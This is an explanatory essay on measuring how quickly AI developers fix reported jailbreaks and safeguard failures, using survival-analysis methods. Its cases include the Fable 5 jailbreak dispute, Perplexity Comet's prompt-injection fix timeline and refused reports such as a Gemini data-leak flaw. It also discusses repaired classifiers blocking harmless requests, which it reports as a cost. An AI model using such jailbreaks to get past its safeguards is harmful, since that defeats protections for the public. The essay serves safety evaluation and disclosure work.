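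Attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time when Peng and colleagues used up to 1,000 imitations of each kind of jailbreak, and 12% of the time when they used none. They also tried a simpler filter that searched for suspicious patterns of text. It did well against the kinds of attack it had seen but lost much more of its effect against the modified versions. If the clock stopped as soon as the reported prompt no longer worked, both repairs would look equally good.

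These experiments used models that are now obsolete, and the researchers chose the modifications themselves. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a more realistic test on about 16,000 prompts from red-teaming. The company trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though putting it into use could take days. However, the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so the test can't show what they would have tried against the new one.

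*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* reports that the security company Sangfor can adapt its commercial classifier to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours with an automated system, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats and passed the other to human staff after failing twice. The updated classifier also performed well on three sets of attacks that the researchers reproduced from other groups' publications and kept out of its training, so it had learned more than the reported prompts.

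Sangfor's 16 hours start when staff begin to confirm a threat, but noticing the threat can be harder. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that detects unfamiliar prompts and retrains itself on them. In that paper's tests, the classifier reached complete protection against new jailbreaks after a median of two updates. In tests reported in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, the classifier never reacted to two new categories of harmful content, because the requests looked ordinary.

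The objection about variants is a good argument against timing the repair of individual prompts, but a weaker one against timing the repair of a whole class of attacks. It remains strong for the hardest cases. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but expects to need weeks or months when an attack reveals a fundamental weakness. If 80 of 100 reported failures take 5 days to fix and the other 20 take 60, the median is 5 days, which doesn't reflect the 20 slower repairs.

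### How much a jailbreak matters

A fast fix matters more for some jailbreaks than for others. Suppose two developers each receive one critical report and nine minor ones. Developer A fixes the critical one in 2 days and the minor ones in 60. Developer B fixes the minor ones in 2 days and the critical one in 60. The median repair time is 60 days for A and 2 days for B, so B looks 30 times faster despite having worse priorities.

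Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale would show this difference. It runs from informational (0) through low, medium and high to critical (4), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a critical jailbreak counts 64 times as much as a low one. Multiplying each waiting time by its weight then gives 668 for Developer A and 3,858 for Developer B, almost six times as much.

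The level comes from adding up scores for the four factors described earlier, which Anthropic calls capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability.

CNAS also proposes four axes, which overlap with Anthropic's but don't match them exactly:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the attacker gains? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
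| How many people can get or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Does it work only for one exchange, or through a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |

The severity of a reported failure can rise before the developer fixes it. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score once it is public. A report that the developer had reasonably put aside could therefore become urgent after a leak. A record of fix times would need to include each grade and the date it was given.

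The draft also lets Anthropic raise a jailbreak's severity level above the calculated score, but not lower it. One possible reason for raising it is that no fix is likely soon. This makes sense for a team handling emergencies, but it would distort a comparison of fix times. Jailbreaks that are slow to fix would move into the higher levels, so severe jailbreaks would seem to take longer to fix partly because of how Anthropic graded them. An analyst could avoid this by using the score from before the adjustment.

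CNAS wants the US government to match its response to the severity of a jailbreak, with options ranging from patching it to verifying users' identities or cutting off public access. The government could also strengthen the computer systems that attackers are likely to target. Strengthening them might reduce the danger more than a quick patch would, but it wouldn't appear in a record of fix times because the jailbreak would still work.

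### How long a delay is safe

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could work out how fast it needs to be. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. Theirs concerns amateurs who want to cause large-scale harm and need an AI model's help over a long period. The yearly risk is:

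R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the model's contribution.

Safeguards reduce risk by making misuse take longer. Suppose someone would need 60 days with an unguarded model to have a 10% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 90 days. That person now needs 150 days for the same 10% chance, and most people will have given up by then. The 90-day estimate comes from red-teaming, so this method also converts expert hours into an estimate of risk.

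A new universal jailbreak removes most of those 90 days but leaves the other 60, so the risk climbs gradually. In an example simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after the safeguards had failed completely. The developer in their example promises to correct dangerous deployments within one month, by improving the safeguards or, if necessary, restricting access. That delay is acceptable because it is shorter than the three months the risk takes to cross the threshold.

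Both figures are illustrations, and the paper calls the one-month period arbitrary. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. If it does, the developer has less than three months. But the method shows that a developer relying on a one-month promise needs the survival curve for dangerous failures to be close to zero by day 30. A median fix time of 5 days doesn't establish that, since a tenth of the failures could still be open then.

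The argument does not hold for harms that need little help from the model. An attacker who needs only a few answers can get them before any developer responds. Clymer and colleagues leave this case open. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single harmful output can do serious damage. For such harms, the difficulty of finding the first jailbreak matters much more than the time the developer takes to fix it.

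### The Fable 5 episode as a test case

Both objections came up in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how quickly the company should have dealt with Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. CNAS notes that, according to the model's documentation, the UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak within hours. The same model could thus look very strong or rather weak when measured in expert hours, depending on which jailbreaks one counted.

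Amazon alerted the government, and Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials on the evening of June 11 or the next morning. An official told Axios that the government then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export control order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

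The government's complaint was largely about speed. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

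Anthropic based its defense on severity. It said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company argued that if governments recalled models for this kind of finding, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

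By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so it would apparently score 0 on the company's own severity scale. The government had set a 90-minute deadline. Tying the deadline to severity wouldn't have settled the dispute, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic published its scale only after the dispute and had an obvious interest in how such cases score. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That supports the company's position, but it is Anthropic's summary of the center's view.

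The dispute ended with a new classifier and the return of Fable 5. How long the fix took depends on which events one chooses:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Government's demand, 1 p.m. on June 12 | Users lose access, about 10 p.m. | About 9 hours |
| Amazon's report, between June 9 and 11 | Users lose access, June 12 | 1 to 3 days |
| Amazon's report | Anthropic announces the new classifier, June 30 | 19 to 21 days |
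| Export control order, June 12 | Users regain access, July 1 | 19 days |
| Amazon's report | Users regain access, July 1 | 20 to 22 days |

When the model went offline on the evening of June 12, the danger of attackers using this jailbreak ended, but customers lost access to the model for 19 days.

None of these figures accurately measures how quickly Anthropic can repair a safeguard, because the company hasn't said when it finished the new classifier and the model's return to users depended on a government decision. Anthropic had earlier said such adjustments take 1 to 10 days, so testing and negotiation probably caused some of the delay. The sister model, Mythos 5, shows that restoring access can have little to do with repairing safeguards. The government approved its return to some US organizations on June 26, although that model has fewer safeguards by design.

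The repair also made Fable 5 less useful, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic had already launched Fable 5 with a wider safety margin than any earlier model. It gave no figure for the increase in blocked requests, but in its 2025 test of rapid retraining, the share of harmless requests blocked in a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Even a much smaller increase would affect many people. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, blocking one more in every thousand would mean 10,000 extra refusals a day.

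A developer can almost always shorten its time to fix by blocking more, so a published fix time should come with the change in wrongly blocked requests. Developers can later undo some of this overblocking. Cunningham and colleagues report that their new system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an early version. Anthropic has promised to keep refining the Fable 5 classifier in the same way, so the repair was still unfinished on July 1 for programmers whose harmless requests it had begun to block.

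## When a failure counts as fixed

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a failure that the browser maker Brave found in a rival product, Perplexity's AI browser Comet. Brave discovered and reported the failure on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged the report and put in a first fix on July 27. Brave retested a day later, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On August 13 the failure appeared to be gone, and on August 20 Brave published its account. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully solved the problem, so Brave reported it again.

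Perplexity's time to fix was 2 days if the first attempt counts as the fix, and 19 days if the fix is dated to Brave's test on August 13. If only a lasting repair counts, the failure was still open after 26 days.

### Choosing the two dates

A failure is dangerous from its discovery at the latest, but often only the finder knows that date. The date of the report is a fairer start for judging developers, and both sides have a record of it. Measuring from acknowledgment would reward developers for replying late, since one that took 40 days to reply and 5 more to repair the failure could publish a time of 5 days. Publication matters because any reader can try the jailbreak from then on, but a developer that finishes the repair before publication has no waiting time to record.

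A first mitigation is easy to date but may not work. Full deployment comes later if users have to install something. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' software, gives developers 90 days from the report to make a fix available to users. Writing about chips and drivers, where a fix passes through several companies, team member Tim Willis (2025) pointed out that users are safe only once they install the update. The team's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, has one column for the date of the fix and another for the first user device known to have it. For one Samsung vulnerability, the list gives a fix time of 54 days and "Unknown" for the first protected device. The gap between fix and deployment is usually small for a chatbot on the developer's own servers, but an AI browser or phone app may also need an update.

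| Clock starts | Clock stops | Question | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reporter's confirmation | How long did an outsider know of a working failure? | 19 days, later withdrawn |
| Report | First mitigation | How soon did the developer try something? | 2 days |
| Report | Full deployment | How soon did every user have the repair? | Unknown |
| Report | Reporter's confirmation | How soon did a test show that the repair worked? | 19 days, later withdrawn |
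| Acknowledgment | First mitigation | How fast were the engineers once someone had read the report? | Same day |
| Publication | Full deployment | How long could any reader exploit the failure? | Still open at last account |

The remaining pairs correspond to variants of these questions. For instance, the time from discovery to first mitigation includes any delay before the finder wrote to the developer.

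The time from report to confirmation is the best single figure for comparing developers, because a company can't shorten it by releasing a fix that doesn't work. But it also depends on how promptly the reporter retests, so the record should include the date of the first mitigation too. Companies that pay for bug reports already measure several response times. HackerOne's *Response Efficiency Dashboard* tracks the time to first response, triage, payment and resolution, and counts a report as on target only if the organization met all of its targets.

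### Failures that happen only some of the time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can get a safe answer nine times and a harmful one on the tenth. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested this by giving 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2, a small and now old model. When they made each request once, the model gave no harmful answers, so someone who retested each request once would have declared all 50 safe. When they made each request 100 times, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though an informal manual review put the share at about 42%.

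If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A jailbreak that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. A repair that blocks a jailbreak 99% of the time, about the rate Anthropic reported for Fable 5, can therefore still fail against someone who keeps trying. "It no longer works" is too vague a definition of fixed. The definition needs a threshold, such as a success rate below 1%, and a number of tries large enough to show that the repair meets it.

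If all n retries fail, the highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce n failures in a row only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for that rate, p, gives roughly 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. It takes about 300 failed retries to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Five failed retries rule out only rates above 45%, by the exact equation.

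Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) show in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* that a short test can miss failures. They gave 5,694 prompts to a small Qwen model five times each, and 4,923 produced no failure. In a separate run of 150 tries per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 prompts (16%) produced at least one failure. The share was 3.8% for a small Gemma model.

Requiring the jailbreak to fail in all 300 tries rejects many good repairs. If the developer has cut the success rate to 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted rate, the jailbreak will still work at least once in 300 tries 26% of the time. A longer test can reject fewer of them. Four or fewer successes in 1,000 tries also show a rate below 1%, and a repair with a true rate of 0.1% would pass that test more than 99% of the time. The tester has to choose the number of tries and the passing threshold beforehand, since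 anyone who keeps trying until something works will eventually defeat almost any repair.

The threshold should depend on the harm. One success in 200 may be tolerable for rude language, but not for instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

#### Mistakes by the judge

Few people will read 300 answers per report, so testers usually have another AI model judge them. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, even a perfect repair has a 95% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 300 tries. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that AI judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. A person should therefore read every answer the judge flags.

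Missed failures are harder to correct, because nobody reads the answers that the judge passes. Broadwater and Broadwater checked 200 answers and found that the judge caught 76% of the failures that a human had identified. With such a judge, showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 395 clean tries instead of 300.

#### What makes a try independent

Each retry should start a new conversation with the settings that ordinary users get. Turning down the randomness isn't a safe shortcut, because *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports harmful answers even at a temperature of zero, the least random setting. Repeating the identical prompt can also give false reassurance if the fix is a safeguard classifier that screens prompts. The classifier will usually give the same text the same score, so 300 copies of one prompt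 may test it only once. The tester therefore needs to try different wordings as well.

### Counting attempts until a model breaks

Some researchers have already used survival analysis to measure how many attempts it takes to make a model fail. The event they track is a bad outcome, as in a cancer study, so a steep curve means a weak model. These studies can help a tester decide how often to retry, but they don't measure how quickly any company responds to a report.

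Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, gave 60 harmful prompts to each of three small models. Topol repeated each prompt word for word, in a new conversation each time, until the model complied or had resisted ten times. Prompts that never worked count as right-censored at ten attempts. The Kaplan-Meier estimates are:

| Model | Prompts still resisted after 5 attempts | After 10 attempts |
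|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |

Phi-3 Mini was clearly weaker than the other two, but the difference between Llama and Qwen could easily be due to chance. Llama's six broken prompts are also uncertain, because if the AI judge wrongly flagged 1% of refusals, ten attempts at each of 60 prompts would produce about six false successes.

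Topol also gives a median of two attempts to break Llama, although the model resisted 90% of the prompts on every attempt. That median must cover only the few prompts that worked. Calculating it this way is the same mistake as timing only the reports that a developer has fixed. The correct median is more than ten attempts for Llama and between six and ten for Phi-3 Mini.

Phi-3 Mini's hazard fell over successive attempts. Each attempt began with a new conversation, so nothing carried over from earlier ones. Topol nevertheless interprets the early attempts as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken, and suggests resetting the conversation as a defense. A simpler explanation is that some prompts work more often than others. Those prompts succeed early and leave the sample, and the hazard falls because mostly difficult ones remain. A developer's rate of fixes can fall for the same reason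 once the easy repairs are finished.

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) measure time in conversation turns. They asked nine models questions, kept the conversations that began with a correct answer, and challenged that answer up to eight times, for example by claiming that an expert disagreed. The event was the first wrong answer, which is a much milder failure than a jailbreak. Conversations with no wrong answer by turn eight were right-censored. The data cover 36,951 turns. In a test sample of 140 conversations, 88 included a wrong answer, which first appeared at turn 5.7 on average. A retest for this kind of failure has to run the whole conversation, because stopping after three turns would miss many failures.

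The study's main finding is that abrupt changes between one prompt and the next sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer, whereas a large total amount of change over the conversation seemed to lower it. The second result needs caution because one of the statistical models behind it uses totals for each conversation, and longer conversations have more time to accumulate change. The same problem could arise in an analysis of fix times. Reports that stay open longer attract more reminders from their senders, so reminders could appear to slow developers down.

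*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) more closely imitates a real attacker, who changes approach after a refusal. The study tried up to ten different plans for each of 176 harmful tasks on more recent models that can use tools. At least one plan worked for 26% to 32% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for 83% to 87% with Qwen3-Next, depending on whether the prompt named the tools.

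#### From the curve to the number of retries

A tester can measure this kind of curve before the developer repairs anything. Suppose a jailbreak works on 20% of attempts. The chance that it hasn't worked yet is 33% after five attempts and 4% after 14. If 14 retries fail after the repair, the tester has good evidence that something has changed. Showing that the rate is now below 1% still takes 300 failed retries. The tester can use the short test for frequent checks and run the long one before declaring the failure fixed.

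Models that are harder to break need more attempts per prompt to reveal their failures. In Topol's experiment, 31 prompts broke Phi-3 Mini within ten attempts, and 26 of them had done so by the fifth. Only four prompts broke Qwen within ten attempts, two of them by the fifth. The Qwen model that Broadwater and Broadwater tested failed on 1,554 prompts within 150 attempts per prompt, but only about half of those prompts had produced a failure by the fifth attempt.

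A tester with too many prompts to test each one thoroughly can start with those that resemble known failures. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to rank the apparently safe prompts by risk, using only the prompts themselves and the first five tries. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 19% for Gemma.

### Repairs that happen between two checks

Suppose a researcher retests a jailbreak every week, and it works on day 14 but not on day 21. The developer fixed it between those two checks, but nobody outside the company knows exactly when, so the fix time is interval-censored.

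Recording day 21 as the fix date makes the developer look up to a week slower than it was. With weekly checks, the error averages about three and a half days, which hardly matters if the median fix time is 60 days but matters a lot if it is five. The error also makes comparisons unfair if one developer's failures are checked weekly and another's monthly. For Comet, the interval runs from day 3, when Brave found the first fix incomplete, to day 19, when the failure seemed to be gone.

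The Turnbull estimator, named after the statistician Bruce Turnbull, calculates a survival curve from intervals like these. Take five reports:

- the developer fixed one between days 7 and 14;
- it fixed two between days 14 and 21;
- it fixed one between days 7 and 21, because the researcher skipped the check on day 14;
- one was still open on day 21.

The fourth report could have been fixed in either week, so the estimator starts by splitting it equally, which gives 1.5 fixes in the earlier week and 2.5 in the later one. The later week now seems more likely, so the estimator splits the report again in the ratio 1.5 to 2.5. It keeps recalculating the totals and splitting the report until the numbers stop changing. One third of the report ends up in the earlier week and two thirds in the later one, the same 1 to 2 ratio as the three fixes whose weeks are certain.

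The estimated share still unfixed is 73% on day 14 and 20% on day 21. The data don't determine the shape of the curve between those days, so a graph should leave a gap or shade the possible range. If researchers checked every report on the same days, the estimator would just give the fraction still open at each check. The estimator is most useful when researchers retest on different schedules or miss scheduled checks.

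Survival analysis assumes that each check gives the right answer. If the researcher tries the jailbreak only five times a week and it still works 20% of the time, all five tries will fail in a third of the weeks, and the record will show a repair that never happened. With 14 tries a week, the risk falls to 4%. The researcher should also run the full test before closing the report, but can still date the repair to the interval in which the jailbreak first stopped working. Otherwise the days the researcher spent testing would count toward the developer's repair time.

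### Partial fixes and new wordings

Close variants of a blocked prompt may still trigger the failure, so the test should include rewordings that the developer hasn't seen, preferably written before the repair.

Averaging the success rate over all rewordings can hide a serious failure. Suppose a tester tries 20 rewordings 50 times each, and the repair blocks 19 of them completely. If the last one works 20% of the time, the tester will see about ten successes in 1,000 tries, an average of 1%. An attacker who finds that rewording will need about five tries on average to succeed. The threshold should therefore apply to the most successful rewording, and the tester should run more trials of any rewording that works even once.

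A repaired model can also detect the form of a jailbreak without detecting the harmful request inside it. Maple and colleagues gave eight models the same harmful requests, both plainly and inside known jailbreaks. On average, the jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11% to 19%, but three models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like one.

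A tester can check whether a fix depends on the form of the reported jailbreak by putting a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, into that form. If the model refuses, the fix probably does depend on the form, and a different form may bring the failure back. Refusing the harmless request is also a kind of overblocking. Retesting the harmful request without the jailbreak is useful too, because a model that answers it has a different problem from the one reported.

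### Failures that come back

An old failure can return in a later model. If the developer fixed it with a classifier and puts the same classifier in front of the new model, the fix may carry over. If the developer instead retrained the old model, the new one may never have had that training. The simplest safeguard is to add a test for every confirmed failure to a collection and run those tests on each new model at release. The time to fix a recurrence should be measured from the release date, not from a new report, because the developer already knows about the failure.

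It can be hard to tell a recurrence from a new failure. Radware, a security company, reported a failure in ChatGPT on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI notified it of the fix on September 3, 77 days later. Radware later found another failure that built on the first. OpenAI patched that one in December 2025, according to the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary. If the first fix stopped the original attack, it should be recorded with its own date. But users whose data was at risk again may reasonably feel that OpenAI had not solved the problem, so a record should list the two failures separately and link them.

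An ordinary survival curve represents such histories poorly because it ends at the first fix. A *multi-state model* lets a failure move back and forth between states. A failure starts as reported and becomes mitigated when the developer tries a repair, confirmed when the repair passes the test, and reopened if the failure is found again. A new repair returns it to mitigated. The Comet failure went from reported to mitigated on day 2 and to reopened on day 3. After another repair on an unpublished date, it was confirmed on day 19 and reopened after publication.

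Each move has its own hazard. Suppose that every week a developer mitigates 40% of the failures that are reported or reopened. Testers confirm half of the mitigated failures each week and reopen another 20%, and 2% of the confirmed ones return. Starting with 100 reports, the expected numbers are:

| Week | Reported | Mitigated, awaiting a verdict | Confirmed | Reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
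| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 36 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 22 | 28 | 38 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 | 22 | 51 | 14 |

After four weeks, the developer has attempted to repair 87 of the 100 failures and could report 87% as fixed. Only 51 have a currently confirmed repair. At least 27 failures still occur, including the 14 that have reopened, and some of the 22 awaiting a verdict probably do too.

The example assumes that a reopened failure is as easy to repair as a new one. That is probably optimistic, since a failure that persists after one repair attempt is likely to be harder to fix than average. With enough reports, an analyst can estimate a separate hazard for second and later repair attempts.

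## Counting reports that are refused, overtaken or still open

Developers close some reports without fixing the failure. In October 2025, Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* described a failure, reported by the security company FireTail, that could make Google's assistant send a user's private information to a stranger. According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google declined to fix it, saying that it wasn't a security bug and "can only result in social engineering", meaning that an attacker would have to trick a person. FireTail found the same failure in DeepSeek and Grok but not in ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude, so it can apparently be prevented.

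### Endings without a fix

| How the wait ends | Can the failure still work? | Date to record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal as out of scope or intended behavior | Yes | The day the developer tells the reporter |
| Closure as not reproducible | Often | The day of closure, with the number of tries |
| Retirement of the model | Not on the developer's servers, but a successor may share it | The day users lose access |
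| Withdrawal of the feature for other reasons | Not unless the feature returns | The day users lose the feature |

All four are competing events. If the developer withdraws a feature *because* of the report, that counts as a fix, though a blunt one.

Closing a report as not reproducible is riskier for AI models than for ordinary software. If a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts, a developer who tries it five times will see nothing wrong 77% of the time.

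AI developers don't appear to publish how many reports end in these ways. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software. Panichella, Canfora and Di Sorbo (2019), in *Won't We Fix this Issue?*, read 667 reports and requests that 97 open-source projects had closed with the label "wontfix". Only 63 (9.4%) described real bugs that the developers chose not to fix, about half the time because a repair was impossible or would take too much work. Another 21% were mistaken reports of problems, and most of the rest asked for features or changes. These shares can't be applied to jailbreak reports, because AI companies' security teams receive few feature requests.

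The study also shows that the label "wontfix" doesn't always mean a refusal. In 1.3% of cases a newer version had already fixed the problem, and in 1.8% the developers said they would fix it later. An analyst who relied on the label would count both groups as refusals. Refusals can also be temporary. Piao and colleagues quote the bank Nubank calling reports about its language-model applications "temporarily out of scope". The multi-state model can account for a developer reopening and fixing a refused report, but the simpler methods below assume that each ending is final.

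Even a refusal can take weeks to get. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* gives a timeline that begins on July 9, 2025, when the security company first asked GitHub for a contact. Tenable couldn't use GitHub's required reporting portal, and submitted its finding through Microsoft, GitHub's owner, on August 6. The reply was that an existing feature should prevent the problem, so the finding was not a security issue. Any count that starts with the formal report leaves out the 28 days before August 6.

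#### Duplicates

A duplicate is a second report of a failure that the developer already knows about. Closing it doesn't show whether the developer will fix the failure, so it shouldn't count as an outcome. Analysts should merge the duplicate with the original and measure time from the date of the first report.

Counting duplicates as endings without a fix would penalize a developer for receiving them. Suppose a developer has received ten reports and fixed 44% of the failures by day 90. Two more researchers then report one of the same failures, and the developer closes both reports on arrival. If those closures counted as endings without a fix, the share fixed would fall to 37%. The opposite mistake is to count each duplicate of a fixed failure as another fix, which gives extra weight to the failures that are easiest to find.

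Developers can hide reports by merging them, since they decide what is a duplicate. They should therefore identify the original whenever they merge a report, and if they refused the original, the merged report counts as refused too.

### Ten reports, four possible outcomes

Suppose a developer receives ten reports, each about a different failure. It fixes four of them, 3, 10, 21 and 45 days after they arrive, and refuses two, after 7 and 14 days. One ends after 30 days when the developer retires the model. The other three are still open when last observed, one after 20 days and two after 90.

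The cumulative incidence of fixes is the share of all reports that the developer has fixed by a given time. The standard way to compute it is the Aalen-Johansen estimator:

F(t) = Σ S × d/n, taken over all fix times up to t

Here d and n mean the same as in the Kaplan-Meier formula. S is the share of reports still open just before each fix, and it falls whenever a report closes, whatever the reason. The same formula gives the cumulative incidence of refusals if d counts refusals instead of fixes.

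| Day | What happened | n | Share open just before (S) | Share ending that day | Fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fix | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 × 1/10 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | Refusal | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 × 1/9 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | Fix | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 1/8 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 14 | Refusal | 7 | 0.70 | 0.70 × 1/7 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 | One open report drops out of sight | 6 | 0.60 | None | 0.20 |
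| 21 | Fix | 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 × 1/5 = 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 30 | Retirement of the model | 4 | 0.48 | 0.48 × 1/4 = 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 45 | Fix | 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 × 1/3 = 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 90 | Observation of two open reports ends | 2 | 0.24 | None | 0.44 |

By day 90, the developer has fixed 44% of the reports and refused 20%. Another 12% have been overtaken because the developer retired the model, and the remaining 24% are still open.

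Each report counts for a tenth of the total until day 20, when one report can no longer be tracked. The estimator divides that report's tenth equally among the five still being tracked, so each of those then counts for 0.12. This raises the estimate to 44%. Dividing four fixes by ten reports would give 40%, but that method treats the lost report as never fixed.

*An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations* (Aalen and Johansen, 1978) introduced a more general estimator, which gives the probability of moving between any number of states when some histories are incomplete. It therefore also works for failures that come back, and it reduces to Kaplan-Meier when the wait can end in only one way.

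### Why refusals are not ordinary censoring

Many analysts would handle the refusals and the retirement differently, by treating them as right-censored and using Kaplan-Meier. Only the four fixes then lower the curve:

9/10 × 7/8 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.42

Censoring the three refused or overtaken reports would raise the estimated share fixed by day 90 from 44% to 58%. Kaplan-Meier shifts the weight of each censored report to those still open, on the assumption that it would have had the same outcomes as they do. As a result, a single fix counts for 21% of all reports by day 45.

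This is reasonable for a report that can no longer be tracked, because the developer may have fixed it later. For a refused report, it in effect assumes that the developer kept working on it after refusing. *On estimands and the analysis of adverse events* (2018), a paper on drug side effects, raises the same objection, that the method implicitly assumes every patient eventually has the side effect, "possibly after death".

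Applying the method to each kind of ending gives 58% fixed, 24% refused and 25% overtaken by retirement. These add up to 107%, when the total should be below 100% because two reports are still open. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) proves that the sum of these estimates is always too high by the end of a study if at least two kinds of ending occur.

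*Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) shows the effect in 16,237 patients hospitalized with heart failure. Kaplan-Meier put the risk of dying from cardiovascular causes within five years at 43.0%, while the cumulative incidence was 36.8%. The cumulative incidence is right, because the researchers followed every patient for five years or until death, and 5,970 patients (36.8%) died of cardiovascular causes.

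#### The question that 58% answers

The 58% estimates the share of reports the developer would have fixed within 90 days if it had refused none and retired no models. This assumes the developer would have fixed those three reports at the same rate as the others.

The records can't confirm that assumption. Tsiatis proved in 1975 that data of this kind don't determine what would have happened without the competing events, unless we assume the different waiting times are independent. The data do limit the possible answers. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, by Bedford and Meilijson, credits these limits to the statistician Peterson. If the developer would not have fixed any of the three by day 90, the share fixed by then is 44%. If it would have fixed each one immediately, the share is 44 + 20 + 12 = 76%.

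The true figure is probably in the lower part of that range. A developer is more likely to refuse reports that are hard to fix or that it considers unimportant, and it has little reason to repair a model it is about to retire. So 58% is probably too high even for the quantity it is meant to estimate.

#### Early refusals do more damage

The size of the error depends partly on when the refusals happen. A medical example from Espuny-Pujol applies directly to AI developers. Two developers each receive 100 reports, fix 30, refuse 40 and leave 30 open. The first makes all its refusals before its first fix, so only 60 reports remain when the fixes begin, and Kaplan-Meier gives a fix rate of 50%. The second makes all its fixes before its first refusal, and Kaplan-Meier correctly gives 30%.

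Real developers are probably closer to the first case, because they reject reports at triage, before engineers start work. In the study by Panichella and colleagues, projects took a median of 16 days to close a report that turned out not to describe a bug, and 52 days to give up on fixing a real bug.

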